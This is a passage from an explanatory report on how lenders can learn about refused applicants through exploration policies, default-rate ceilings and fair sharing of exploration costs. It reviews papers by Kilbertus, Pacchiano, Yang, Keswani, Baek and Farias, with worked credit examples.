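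Any fixed threshold, even a low one, leaves some people untested, so starting low is only a partial solution. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can remain stuck with its current approval rule if it updates its model only in response to errors on past borrowers. If everyone it lends to repays, as the model predicted, there are no errors to correct and nothing prompts the lender to approve anybody new. The proof does not cover every model, since some will happen to make correct predictions about people outside the data.

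The remedy is called an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The lender then divides each outcome by that chance, so a borrower who had a one-in-twenty chance of approval counts as twenty borrowers. This weighting removes the bias but makes the estimates very noisy when the chance of approval is very small. A single extra default among the one-in-twenty borrowers, for example, adds 20 to the estimated number of defaulters.

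A lender could satisfy the requirement by deciding every application by coin toss, but Kilbertus and colleagues call full randomisation unacceptable or unethical in practice. They prefer a "semi-logistic" policy, which approves everyone who qualifies under the current model and gives the rest a chance of approval that depends on their score. This avoids a possible drawback of the Manila trial, because nobody who would normally qualify loses a loan to chance. But any randomness means that two similar applicants can get different answers, which Lee and colleagues see as a legal risk.

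This kind of exploration can take a long time to show a benefit. Lee and colleagues note that in experiments by Kilbertus's group, policies with a random element did not overtake fixed thresholds until the fiftieth round. If a lender updated its model every quarter, 50 rounds would take twelve and a half years.

How long a lender should keep exploring also depends on how much it values future profits. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied a simplified case in which the lender cannot tell applicants apart. A lender that discounts future profits should stop lending once the results are bad enough, even at the risk of abandoning a good group. A lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always leave some chance of approval, as Kilbertus and colleagues also advise. Real lenders discount the future, so they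 have less reason to keep exploring than a theory without discounting suggests.

### Pretending that an applicant repaid

It is hard to calculate reliable intervals for neural networks, which can fit much more complicated patterns than a logistic regression. Pseudo-Label Optimism, or PLOT, the method that Pacchiano and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets round this by testing how easily the model changes its mind. It works as follows:

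1. The lender approves everyone in the first batch and trains a model on the results.
2. When a new batch arrives, the lender finds the applicants whom the model would refuse and selects some of them at random.
3. It temporarily adds those applicants to its data as though they had repaid. These invented outcomes are the pseudo-labels.
4. It makes a copy of the model and trains the copy on the real and invented outcomes together.
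5. It approves the applicants whom the copy expects to repay.
6. It throws away the invented outcomes, records the real ones for everybody it approved, and repeats the process with the next batch.

A simplified example shows why this singles out people the lender knows little about. Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and estimates that chance from similar past borrowers. One applicant resembles three past borrowers, of whom one repaid. Another resembles 300, of whom 100 repaid. Both have an estimated 33% chance of repaying. Adding one invented repayment raises the first applicant's estimate to two in four, or 50%, so the lender approves the loan. It raises the second applicant's estimate only to 101 in 301, or 34%, so the lender still refuses.

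The invented repayment looks like the trick in the counterfactual objective, but its influence fades as real outcomes accumulate for similar applicants. When a mistaken approval ends in default, that default also makes the next such approval less likely.

Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT on three standard data sets, none of which concerns loans. The tasks were to identify people earning over $50,000, customers who responded to a bank's marketing, and handwritten fives. Each correct acceptance added 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracted 1. Each test ran for 2,000 batches of 32 cases, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

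PLOT's regret was competitive with that of the other methods on all three tasks and lower on the handwritten digits. The other methods were a greedy method that never explores on purpose, epsilon-greedy, and NeuralUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to a neural network's predictions. PLOT's results also varied much less from run to run than those of the greedy method or NeuralUCB. Among cases that the ordinary model would have rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one, so its choices were much better than random.

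The tests were easier than lending in two ways. First, the method received the outcome of each batch before deciding on the next. A lender that handled 32 applicants a day and made four-month loans would have decided on about 3,800 people before its first loan came due. Second, the equal rewards in the tests understate what exploration would cost a lender. For our lender, a default wipes out the profit on six good loans, so even a method that picks well among rejected applicants could lose a lot of money.

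PLOT's regret is proven to grow only logarithmically, which is very slowly, if nobody's chance of repaying is close to the break-even point. This condition rules out marginal applicants, who are often the people a lender is most likely to explore with. The proof also requires the lender to know how wide the empty gap around the break-even point is and to use settings that Pacchiano and colleagues did not use in their experiments.

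### When applicants react to the rule

All these methods assume that a lender's rule does not change how likely applicants with a given record are to repay. But people may pay off a card because they have heard that this improves their chances of approval, and a loan can raise or lower a credit score. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens when applicants react in this way and the lender sees repayment only for those it approves.

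Earlier research showed that if a lender sees everyone's outcome and applicants do not react too strongly, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that is best for the population its own use produces. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining only on approved applicants can end up as far from that stable model as the range of possible models allows.

This can happen even when nobody reacts. In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The model is so simple that it can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. A lender that starts by approving only the smaller type sees only repayments, so each round of retraining confirms its choice, and it keeps refusing the other 90%, who would also have repaid.

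Their solution is to give each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates and train the model against the worst case. The range is based on the repayment rates of similar approved applicants and a limit on how much rates can differ between applicants with similar characteristics. Suppose people with a score of 600 repay 85% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of score. The repayment rate at 580 must then be between 81% and 89%. At 500 the range is 65% to 100%, which is much less useful.

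Valdrighi and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on FICO data, with 100,000 applicants and 400 rounds of retraining. After each round, an applicant's credit score rose if they were more likely than not to repay and fell otherwise, with larger changes for people the model rated highly. The worst-case method performed almost as well as a lender that could see every outcome, and came closer to the stable model than the other methods. Pooling data from the last three rounds made almost no difference to a lender that learned only from approved applicants, because the older data also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants.

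The method still needs the limit on how quickly repayment changes, which a lender with a fixed threshold cannot work out from its own customers. The lender could ask experts for a cautious figure or approve some applicants at random. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the method the true value, 0.15. Their estimates from random approvals averaged 0.457 with 200 approvals, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. Using the estimate from 2,000 approvals, which was nearly twice the true value, hardly affected the model's performance but left the model further from the stable one.

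So a lender might manage with a single random sample about the size of Monedo's instead of exploring in every round. That sample would still do harm, since two thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad. Valdrighi and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much social harm comes from using worse models to gather data. Their simulation does include one effect on borrowers that regret does not measure. Lending to people who will probably default lowers their scores, so they return as weaker applicants than they were before the loan.

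## Limiting how far below the threshold a lender explores

A lender that gives every applicant some chance of approval, as Kilbertus and colleagues recommend, will make some loans to people who are almost certain to default. In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2022) propose setting a lower bound beneath the approval threshold. Their lender approves everyone at or above the threshold, approves people between the bound and the threshold with a set probability, and refuses everyone below the bound. The South African loan officers did much the same by hand when they removed the "egregious" cases before the random draw.

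The lender starts from old data that may be wrong. After each batch of loans, it updates its estimates and then moves both the threshold and the bound.

### Where the bound falls

For each group of applicants, the lender estimates how credit scores are spread among people who would repay and among people who would default. It sets the threshold at the score that leads to the fewest wrong decisions, counting a default and a wrong refusal as equally bad.

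The bound depends on the estimated scores of would-be defaulters. The lender picks a reference point ω among them, such as the median. If F(x) is the estimated share of would-be defaulters who score below x, and θ is the threshold, the lower bound LB is the score at which

F(LB) = 2 × F(ω) − F(θ)

This puts the reference point halfway between the bound and the threshold, measured by the number of would-be defaulters. If the reference point is the 60th percentile of would-be defaulters and the threshold is the 80th, the bound is the 40th, because 2 × 60 − 80 = 40. If the lender raises the reference point to the 70th percentile, the bound rises to the 60th.

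With the bound at the 40th percentile, 40% of would-be defaulters fall in the band where the lender explores. Another 20% score above the threshold and get loans anyway. If the lender approves one in ten people in the band, it lends to a further 4% of would-be defaulters. If it approves half of them, it lends to a further 20%, which doubles the number of borrowers who default. Raising the bound to the 60th percentile would halve these additions. So a bound offers little protection unless the chance of approval within the band is also low.

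The formula also has the awkward effect that a lender that becomes stricter about ordinary loans will explore further down, unless it raises the reference point too. For example, if the lender raises its threshold to the 90th percentile and keeps the reference point at the 60th, the bound drops to the 30th.

### How the estimates go wrong and how exploration corrects them

In some of the paper's simulations, would-be defaulters score 7 on average and repayers score 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. If there are equal numbers of each, the best threshold is 8.5. A lender that approves only people above 8.5 will see defaulters with an average score of about 8.9, because only unusually high-scoring defaulters get a loan. The repayers it sees will average 10.1. If it assumes these averages hold for all applicants, it will move the threshold to about 9.5 and refuse nearly a third of repayers,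 up from 7%. Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that learns only from people above its threshold overestimates the scores of both groups.

Now suppose the lender believes that the averages are 8 and 11, each one point too high. It sets the threshold at 9.5. With the median defaulter as the reference point, the bound is 6.5. If the lender's beliefs were right, half of the defaulters in the band would score below 8, but 78% do. The lender moves its estimate to the observed median, about 7.4, and recalculates the threshold and bound. It repeats this until the estimate settles at 7, where defaulters in the band split evenly around it. By then the threshold has fallen to 8.5 and the bound to 5.5, so the lender can reach some people it would not have considered at the start.

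A lender that approves only some of the people in the band below the threshold has to keep its data in proportion. If it approves 10% of them, it updates its estimates with all of those loans but only a random 10% of the loans above the threshold. Otherwise the loans above the threshold would be overrepresented and push the estimates back up.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as loans accumulate, under several assumptions. The main one is that the lender knows everything about the shape of each distribution except one number, such as its average. The distributions must also have a single peak, the threshold must lie between the reference points for defaulters and repayers, and exploration must never stop completely.

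A lender that knew the shape of the distribution would hardly need to explore. It could calculate that defaulters who average 8.9 above a threshold of 8.5 must come from a population that averages 7. An appendix to the paper makes a similar correction when both the average and the spread are unknown. The proof shows only that bounded exploration beats taking skewed data at face value, which is a weak comparison. A better reason to explore is that lenders do not know the shape of the distribution below their threshold, but the proof does not cover that case.

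### Speed and cost compared with exploring without a floor

In the simulations, exploring without a floor corrected the estimates faster. The difference was larger for defaulters than for repayers, and larger still when the lender initially overestimated defaulters' scores, because lending to low scorers reveals that mistake soonest.

Exploring without a floor also led to fewer wrong decisions in total. Of the bounded versions, the one with its reference point at the 50th percentile led to fewer mistakes than the one at the 60th, which explores less deeply. The order reversed when the researchers weighted mistakes exponentially, so that a default by a very low scorer counted far more than a default by someone just below the threshold.

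The claim that a floor saves money therefore depends on this weighting. A simple count of mistakes already reflects that low scorers default more often, so the extra weight makes sense only if each of their defaults also costs more. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*, suggest that people with lower scores might default on a larger part of the loan. That is plausible, but an exponential increase is a strong assumption.

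A simpler argument for a floor is that a lender should not count its two kinds of mistake equally. The lender in our running example loses 600 on a default but misses a gain of only 100 when it refuses a good customer. When the researchers tried reference points at the 50th, 55th and 60th percentiles, deeper exploration led to more loans to people who defaulted and, eventually, fewer refusals of people who would have repaid. Anyone who cares mainly about the number of defaults therefore has a reason to prefer shallow exploration, however the lender weighs the two mistakes.

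In all of these comparisons, cost means the lender's mistakes. The paper's formula for exploration errors subtracts the number of exploratory loans that are repaid from the number that are not. If 50 exploratory borrowers repay and 50 default, the formula gives a cost of zero. But our lender would have lost 25,000, and 50 people would have a default on their record.

### The FICO test

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, extend the method and test it on several data sets. One contains 174,048 records of FICO scores and defaults, divided into white and non-white groups. The researchers used 0.3% of the records, or about 520, to form the lender's first estimates, then introduced the rest as new applicants. The table gives the average scores that those estimates imply, on a scale from 0 to 1.

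| Group | Lender's first estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| White, repaid | 0.648 | 0.630 |
| White, defaulted | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| Non-white, repaid | 0.550 | 0.514 |
| Non-white, defaulted | 0.205 | 0.174 |

The first estimates had larger errors for non-white applicants than for white applicants, about twice as large for repayers and four times as large for defaulters. Bounded exploration corrected the estimates for both white and non-white applicants. The lender's decisions became more accurate, and approval rates for applicants who would repay became more similar across the two groups.

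But the test used a great deal of exploration. Everyone in the band got a loan at first. The chance of approval then fell by 10 percentage points after every 17,000 applicants, and it averaged about 55% over the whole run. With the bound at the 40th percentile and the threshold at the 80th, as in the earlier example, approving about 55% of the band would more than double the number of borrowers who default. The test is evidence that the method can correct a lender's estimates, but not that it can do so with few exploratory loans.

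The test also favoured the method. Each distribution had two parameters, and the lender started with the correct value of one, so the assumption that only one was unknown held by design. A lender that knows little about newcomers would not start with that information.

Fairness rules change how fast the lender learns about each group. If a rule lowers one group's threshold from the 80th percentile to the 75th, and the reference point stays at the 60th, the bound rises from the 40th to the 45th. The band shrinks at both ends, so the estimates for that group take longer to correct. In the simulations, this happened to the minority group under a rule requiring the same chance of approval for good applicants in both groups. Slower learning isn't necessarily bad for the group, because more of its members get ordinary loans. In the same simulations, a single threshold for everyone sped up learning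 about the minority group and slowed it for the majority.

A test on American census records, where the task was to predict high incomes, is less encouraging for small groups. The data included only 1,080 non-white high earners. The estimate for them moved toward the true value but reached it only after the real records ran out and the researchers added synthetic ones. Yang and colleagues accept that the method works best for well-represented groups, but the groups a credit model is unsure about are often not well represented. In the same data, reducing several characteristics to the single score the method requires cut accuracy from 83% to 78%.

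### A smaller loan as a test

The 2025 paper also analyses, in theory, offering people in the band a smaller loan than they asked for. Loan ladders in Nigeria and Kenya already work this way.

Its model has two stages. In the first, the lender gives people in the band either full or small loans, then updates its estimates and sets a new threshold. In the second, it makes only ordinary lending decisions, because no later stage could benefit from exploration. The total cost is the lender's losses from exploring in the first stage plus its losses from wrong decisions in both stages.

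Small loans cost the lender less, but their results are less reliable, because someone who would default on a full loan may repay a small one. In the model, γ is the probability of this happening. Anyone who repays the small loan is recorded as a good customer.

Suppose 100 people in the band apply to our lender, and 40 of them would default on a full loan. If all 100 get full loans, the lender earns 6,000 from those who repay and loses 24,000 on the rest, for a net loss of 18,000. If it makes loans a tenth of the size and γ is 50%, only 20 people default. It then earns 800 and loses 1,200, for a net loss of 400. But the default rate it observes is 20%, while the rate on full loans would be 40%.

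If the lender knew γ, it could correct for this by dividing the 20% by 1 − γ. But to learn γ, it would have to give full loans to some of the people who repaid small ones, and some of them would default. The paper's proof excludes repaid small loans in the band from the estimates, which slows learning but doesn't skew it. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, full loans produce a second-stage threshold that is, on average, at least as close to the best one as the threshold small loans produce.

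Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which small loans are sure to cost less overall, if everyone in the band gets a loan:

(1 − N₂/N₁) × (600d − 100r) ≥ 60 × (1 − γ) × d

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two stages, d is the share who would default on a full loan, and r is the share who would repay it. The other figures are our lender's loss on a full default, its missed gain on a good customer and its loss on a small default.

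If 20% of applicants would default and γ is 50%, the condition holds only if the second stage has at most 85% as many applicants as the first. This is restrictive because a lender usually explores to make better decisions about a larger group of later applicants.

Small loans can still be cheaper when the condition fails. In tests on the FICO and census data, with 500 applicants in each stage and γ at 50%, they had a lower total cost than full loans, although the estimates improved more slowly.

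By the paper's own definition, a high γ means that the small loan is worse at identifying bad risks, although the paper describes it as a sign of accuracy. A high γ helps to meet the condition only because fewer small loans go bad. If γ were 100%, nobody would default on a small loan, and the lender would learn nothing about who would default on a full one.

The model also assumes that anyone who fails to repay a small loan would fail to repay a full one. Some of the African phone lenders' borrowers apparently forget very small debts, which casts doubt on this assumption.

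### The people below the bound

The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues examines what a lender can guarantee if it does not assume that it knows the shape of the distribution. It starts from a standard result about random samples. If a lender estimates a distribution of scores from n people chosen at random, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than η at any point is at most

2 × e^(−2nη²)

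With 8,000 people, the chance of an error above 1.5 percentage points is at most 5.5%. When a lender explores down to a bound, the formula splits into separate terms for people above the threshold, in the band and below the bound. New loans shrink the first two terms. The term for people below the bound depends on the records the lender started with, so no number of loans above the bound can eliminate it.

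The earlier proof that the estimates become correct still holds, because it assumes the shape of the score distribution is known. Under that assumption, the lender can infer the scores it cannot see from those it can. Without it, the lender learns nothing about anyone below the bound.

The 2024 paper illustrates this with 8,000 initial records and 40,000 later applicants. About 26% of applicants fall in the band and 37% below the bound. The guarantee becomes tighter than with no exploration only once the lender approves about 10% of the band, or roughly 1,000 people. Approving 20% of the band is nearly as good as approving all of it. A lender that approved 5% would still learn something, but it could not prove a tighter guarantee, because splitting the formula makes the guarantee looser.

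The lender could also divide the band and give people near the threshold a higher chance of a loan than those near the bound. This costs less, but each extra division weakens the guarantee further.

Whether the lender's remaining ignorance matters depends on who scores below the bound. If most of them have long records of missed payments, the lender loses little by never testing them. But suppose most repayers score around 10, while newcomers who would also repay score around 4 because their credit files are short. Repayers' scores then have two peaks, which breaks one of the proof's assumptions. With the bound at 5.5, the lender would almost never lend to these newcomers, and its estimates could look stable while it kept refusing them.

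A separate bound for newcomers would help only if the lender had enough data on them. Our lender has seen ten newcomers default. Unless it assumes a shape for the distribution of scores, the 40th percentile score among newcomers who would default could plausibly lie anywhere between the second-lowest and the eighth-lowest of the ten it has seen.

The number of people below a bound can be large. In the LendingClub data used in *Hidden Tails*, 46% of the 2012 applications, or about 180,000, had scores below 660, and none led to a loan. If LendingClub had explored down to 620, it would still have learned nothing about applicants below that.

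*Hidden Tails* proposes choosing whose outcomes to reveal by how much they would reduce uncertainty about a model's largest errors, rather than by how close people are to the threshold. In tests that hid some known loan outcomes, revealing about 16% of them this way removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. But the theory requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of being observed, which is not the case if a lender has always refused everyone below a certain score.

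## Capping the share of approved loans that default

A floor limits which applicants can get exploratory loans, but not how many of those loans default. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit defaults directly. Their lender sets a ceiling, such as 10%, on the share of approved applicants who default (the false discovery rate), and tries to stay under it in every round of lending, exploratory loans included. The ceiling is meant to avoid heavy early losses, which a bank would be unlikely to accept for the sake of better decisions later.

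### Known and unexplored applicants

The method sorts applicants into types. A type is a combination of recorded characteristics and group, such as newcomers in their thirties with one credit account. At first every type is unexplored. Each round adds to a type's tally according to how likely the lender was to sample it, and once the tally passes a set level the type counts as known for good. A round goes as follows:

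1. The lender fits a classifier, a model that sorts applicants into approvals and refusals, to its records on known types. It chooses the most profitable classifier that keeps defaults under a stricter ceiling, say 8%, and approves at least a minimum share of applicants. It reweights the records first, because past approvals over-represent some types.
2. It approves the applicants of known types whom the classifier accepts.
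3. It works out how many exploratory loans will fit under the overall ceiling.
4. It draws that many people at random from the unexplored types.
5. It records who repaid and updates the tallies.

(As written, the method approves nobody in the first round, because no type is known yet. A lender would have to begin with its old rule.)

The draw in step 4 must give every unexplored type some chance, but the chances can differ. One option is to give each applicant a weight of

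β + (1 − β) × f

where f is 1 if the classifier would approve them and 0 if it would not. If β is 0.2, people the classifier likes are five times as likely to get an exploratory loan. This should reduce defaults, but it also carries over any bias in the classifier.

Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying each weight by the applicant's group's share of the unexplored applicants, so that groups the lender has neglected get more loans. Taken literally, this reduces a small group's share of the loans. Suppose the unexplored applicants are 80 locals and 20 newcomers, and the classifier rates them all alike. A random draw would give newcomers 20% of the exploratory loans. With the group weights, newcomers' total weight is 20 × 0.2 = 4 and locals' is 80 × 0.8 = 64, so newcomers get about 6%. An alternative in the paper's appendix divides by the group's share of all applicants instead.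 If newcomers are also 20% of all applicants, the two groups would get equal shares of the exploratory loans.

### How many exploratory loans fit under the ceiling

Suppose ordinary loans default at a rate d₀, exploratory loans default at a higher rate d₁, and the ceiling is a. If exploratory loans make up a share e of all loans, the lender needs

(1 − e) × d₀ + e × d₁ ≤ a

which gives

e ≤ (a − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

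If 8% of ordinary loans and 25% of exploratory loans default, a lender that caps the overall default rate at 10% can make at most 11.8% of its approved loans exploratory (0.02 / 0.17). A lender with 900 ordinary loans could add 120 exploratory ones, of which about 30 would default.

The budget depends heavily on d₁, which the lender does not yet know.

| Assumed default rate on exploratory loans | Largest share of all loans | Exploratory loans per 900 ordinary ones |
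|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50% | 900 |
| 25% | 11.8% | 120 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 45 |
| 100% | 2.2% | 20 |

Keswani and colleagues use the last row. Their budget assumes that every exploratory borrower will default, so it holds however many actually do. In the South African trial, by contrast, exploratory loans made up 11% of the loans to new customers and raised the overall default rate only from 23.6% to 24.1%.

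A lender that guesses d₁ too low will exceed its default ceiling. If it plans for 25% and half of the 120 exploratory borrowers default, the overall rate is 12.9%. The lender may also take a long time to notice. If it lends to 120 exploratory borrowers every quarter and needs a year to see results, it will have made 480 exploratory loans before the first outcomes arrive, and 240 of those borrowers will default. Starting with 20 a quarter would reduce this to 80 loans and 40 defaults.

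After that, the budget can grow. If 20 of the first 80 borrowers default, the upper end of the 95% interval for d₁ is about 34%, and a lender planning for that rate can make about 73 exploratory loans a quarter. This is safe only while the lender keeps lending to the same kind of applicant, since the next types it tries could default much more often.

Chance is another reason to start small. The formula sets the expected default rate at the ceiling, so a lender that used its whole budget of 120 would have a default rate above 10% in about half of all quarters, even if it had d₁ exactly right. To stay below 10% in 95% of quarters, it could make only about 27 exploratory loans, which is close to the worst-case budget of 20.

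### Three guarantees and their conditions

Keswani and colleagues prove three things about their method, each with high probability:

- The default rate among approved applicants stays under the ceiling in every round, apart from a small margin of error in the proof.
- For each group, the newest classifier does about as well as any earlier one, or better, on the types that are known so far. This requires the lender to be able to fit a separate classifier for each group.
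- After enough rounds, the classifier does about as well for each group as the best one the lender could have chosen under the same ceiling with full knowledge of who repays. Groups that the lender samples more heavily get there sooner.

The proofs assume that applicants in every round come from the same population and that the lender sees all outcomes before the next round begins. The lender's old rule must already keep defaults under the ceiling and approve a reasonable share of applicants. The proofs also require a limited number of types and a great many applicants.

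The last condition in the proof is severe. Suppose a lender has only ten types, approves at least half of its applicants, reserves two percentage points of the ceiling for exploration and wants estimates accurate to within five points. With the tally level from the paper's experiments and 95% confidence, the condition requires more than a billion applicants per round. Bounds like this are usually very loose, and a real lender might do well with far fewer applicants, but no lender could rely on the proof itself.

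The third guarantee may also be slow to take effect. If the lender samples every type equally, the proven upper limit is as many rounds as there are types. With 200 types and quarterly rounds, that limit would be 50 years.

### Tests on incomes and old German loans

The larger of the two tests used census-type records of about 251,000 Californians. The method had to identify people who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for people who would repay. The researchers split the records into 40 random batches and gave the method a deliberately skewed starting set, which contained 90% of the high earners in the first batch but only 10% of the others. Each correct approval earned 200 and each wrong one cost 500, so lending would break even if 28.6% of approvals were wrong. The researchers capped that share at 15%.

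The other test uses 1,000 German credit records, with 500 drawn at random for each round. The table shows average results per round. Groups are defined by race in the income data and by gender in the German data.

| Method | Revenue, incomes | Wrong approvals, incomes | Revenue, German | Wrong approvals, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, no group adjustments | 71,500 | 15% | 6,400 | 11% |
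| Keswani and colleagues, group adjustments in both steps | 74,100 | 15% | 8,800 | 11% |
| Same ceiling, no exploration | 71,100 | 14% | 8,700 | 13% |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44,900 | 12% | 9,700 | 24% |
| Yang and colleagues | −14,700 | 35% | −1,700 | 29% |
| Model trained on complete outcomes | 75,700 | 14% | 9,700 | 15% |

The method came close to a model trained on complete outcomes, but so did the version without exploration. The version without exploration also limited the difference in approval rates between groups, so the fairest comparison is with the exploring version that applied the same limit only to its classifier. In that comparison, exploration raised revenue by 3% on the income data and lowered it by 5% on the German data. When the researchers used gender instead of race in the income data, exploration raised revenue by 8%.

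The effect on group gaps is also mixed. Among people who deserved approval, the racial gap in the chance of getting it was 11 points without exploration and 6 points with exploration and both group adjustments. The gender gap was 3 points without exploration and 8 points with it.

The income test also explored less than the method's name suggests. The stricter ceiling for ordinary approvals started at 7.5% and rose every round. It reached 15% by round 32, which left no room for exploratory approvals in the last rounds. The rate of wrong approvals averaged 15% with a spread of about 2 points, so some results must have exceeded the 15% ceiling.

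The competing methods had no ceiling on defaults. The poor result for Yang and colleagues' method may be partly due to the set-up. Keswani's team had to adapt its code to work in rounds, and the method treats a default and a wrong refusal as equally bad, while the test counted a wrong approval two and a half times as much as a wrong refusal. On the German data, Kilbertus and colleagues' method earned as much as the model with complete outcomes, although 24% of its approvals were wrong. A lender interested only in revenue would have no reason to prefer the 11% that Keswani's method achieved, so the ceiling there matters mainly for the borrowers.

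Another competing method, which also learns from the records of refused applicants, shows why the ceiling should apply in every round. On the income data, the share of its approvals that were wrong averaged 12% across rounds, yet it lost 17,200 a round. If that share had been 12% in every round, it would have earned 116 per approval. It lost money because it wrongly approved very many people in the first few rounds, and a simple average counts those rounds the same as later ones.

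The two data sets provide little evidence about modern lending. One records income rather than repayment, and the German records date from 1973 to 1975. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the German sample heavily over-represents bad loans, and the widely used version has severe coding errors. The researchers also drew 500 records from the same 1,000 each time, so later draws repeated people from earlier ones.

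### A cutoff that adjusts itself

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback*, apply a ceiling to decisions made one at a time. Their method is for treatments in general, but a lender could use it too. The lender would decide a shrinking share of applications at random. For the rest, it would estimate each applicant's chance of default, approve those below a cutoff, and adjust the cutoff after each loan. With a 10% ceiling, a default lowers the cutoff nine times as far as a repayment raises it, so the cutoff settles where about one in ten of these loans defaults. The exploratory loans, which are those approved at random, count towards the default rate but do not move the cutoff.

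This removes the need for a fixed exploration budget, but the guarantee applies only in the long run. The default rate approaches the ceiling as the number of applicants grows, possibly very slowly. With ten characteristics and moderately smooth relationships between them and the outcome, the number of applicants must grow about 250-fold to halve the proven margin of error.

In simulations with a 10% target and 50,000 applicants, the rate soon came close to the target in the simplest setting. In the most complex setting, the rate stayed moderately above 10% with three of the four estimation methods. A small excess remained even when the simulated decision-maker knew the true probabilities, which fits the theory that exploratory decisions add errors of their own. The only test on real data involved recommending jokes, and the rate there ended close to 10%. The method also starts from a randomised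 sample (2,000 people in most of the simulations), so a lender would first need something like Monedo's random loans. Gu and colleagues leave delayed outcomes, changing populations and guarantees for a limited number of applicants to future work.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, drop the assumption that the population stays the same and let each decision affect an applicant's later finances. They also show that a lender cannot judge fairness from approved applicants alone. Suppose it wants people who would repay to have the same chance of approval in every group. Among approved applicants that chance is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero. Predicting the missing outcomes introduces a different error. If the lender refuses 60% of newcomers and underestimates the repayment rate of those it refuses by 10 points, its estimate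 for all newcomers will be 6 points too low.

### One ceiling for everyone, or one for each group

A lender sees which approved applicants default, so it can check the default rate for each group separately. A cap on the default rate across all approved loans does not require it to do so.

Suppose our lender makes 900 ordinary loans to locals, of which 8% default, and 100 exploratory loans to newcomers, of which 25% default. That is 72 + 25 = 97 defaults in 1,000 loans, or 9.7%. The lender stays under its 10% ceiling even though a quarter of the newcomers default.

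A separate 10% ceiling for newcomers would rule this out. If every loan to a newcomer is exploratory and a quarter of those loans default, the lender cannot make any. It can explore only if it also makes safer loans to the same group. Suppose 90 of its 900 ordinary loans each quarter go to newcomers with longer records, who default at 8%. The budget formula then allows 12 exploratory loans to newcomers, compared with 120 under a pooled ceiling. The budget shrinks in proportion to the group's share of ordinary loans, so the lender learns most slowly about the smallest groups.

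The next table compares these ceilings with one set at the lender's break-even rate. The last column shows how long the lender would take to make 451 loans, enough to estimate a true default rate of 12% to within 3 points, if it kept planning for a default rate of 25%.

| Ceiling | Exploratory loans per quarter | Expected default rate, all loans to newcomers, if d₁ is 25% | Time to make 451 exploratory loans |
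|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on all loans together | 120 | 18% | about 1 year |
| 14.3% on loans to newcomers | 52 | 14% | just over 2 years |
| 10% on loans to newcomers | 12 | 10% | over 9 years |

Lending slowly limits losses if the group is a bad risk. At a true default rate of 25%, about 63 results are enough to show that the loans lose money. If results take a year, a lender making 120 exploratory loans a quarter will have made 480 by the time it finds out, and about 120 of them will default. A lender making 12 a quarter takes more than two years to find out, but by then it has made only 108 loans, of which about 27 will default.

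If the true default rate is 12%, lending to these newcomers would be profitable, but the strict 10% ceiling would still limit it. However much the lender learned, it could lend to them only in proportion to its safer loans to other newcomers. A group ceiling at the break-even rate avoids this.

Neither kind of ceiling limits the number of people who default. A lender with 90,000 ordinary loans a quarter could make 12,000 exploratory loans under the pooled ceiling, and 3,000 of those borrowers would default, even though the lender could have learned what it needed from a few hundred loans. It would need a separate cap on the number of exploratory loans, based on how many outcomes it needs to see.

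## How the cost is divided between groups, lenders and the public

A cap on the number of exploratory loans limits the total cost of learning, but someone must still bear it. Some groups of applicants may take more of the risk than others. The lender can recover its losses by charging borrowers more or accept a lower profit, and a government can cover part of the cost.

### Why the cheapest experiment uses the worst-off group

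*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies how learning algorithms spread regret (the reward lost by not always making the best choice) across groups. In its simplest example, members of group A can use option 1 or option 2, and members of group B can use option 1 or option 3. Option 2 is worth 0.5 and option 3 is worth 0.7. Option 1 is worth nothing, but the algorithm does not know this yet. Each time someone tries option 1, they lose 0.5 if they are in group A and 0.7 if they are in group B. Both groups benefit from the result, so total regret is lowest if only group A does the testing.

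Optimistic algorithms produce this division without anybody intending it. They try option 1 whenever the top of its estimated range is above the value of the person's alternative. The range slowly widens between trials, and its top passes 0.5, the value of group A's alternative, before it reaches 0.7, the value of group B's. The algorithm then tries option 1 on someone in group A, which narrows the range again, so it almost never tries option 1 on group B. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds, group B's losses hardly grew after about round 200.

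Baek and Farias prove that if one group's best option is worse than every other group's, that group gains nothing from sharing information under any method with the lowest possible long-run regret. It loses as much as it would have lost by learning alone.

This applies more closely to a lender testing something it might later offer to everybody, such as a new repayment schedule. It does not describe a lender that approves newcomers to learn about newcomers, since little of what that lender learns applies to anyone else. Suppose our lender earns 44 on an average loan to its usual customers, 8% of whom default, and refuses newcomers. If the new schedule would lose 20 a loan, each test costs 64 with a usual customer, counting the 44 the lender would otherwise have earned, but only 20 with a newcomer, whom it would otherwise have refused.

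### A fairer split and what it costs

To find a fairer division, Baek and Farias turn to bargaining theory. They define a group's gain as the regret it would have had by learning alone minus its regret under the shared method. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises

log(gain of group A) + log(gain of group B)

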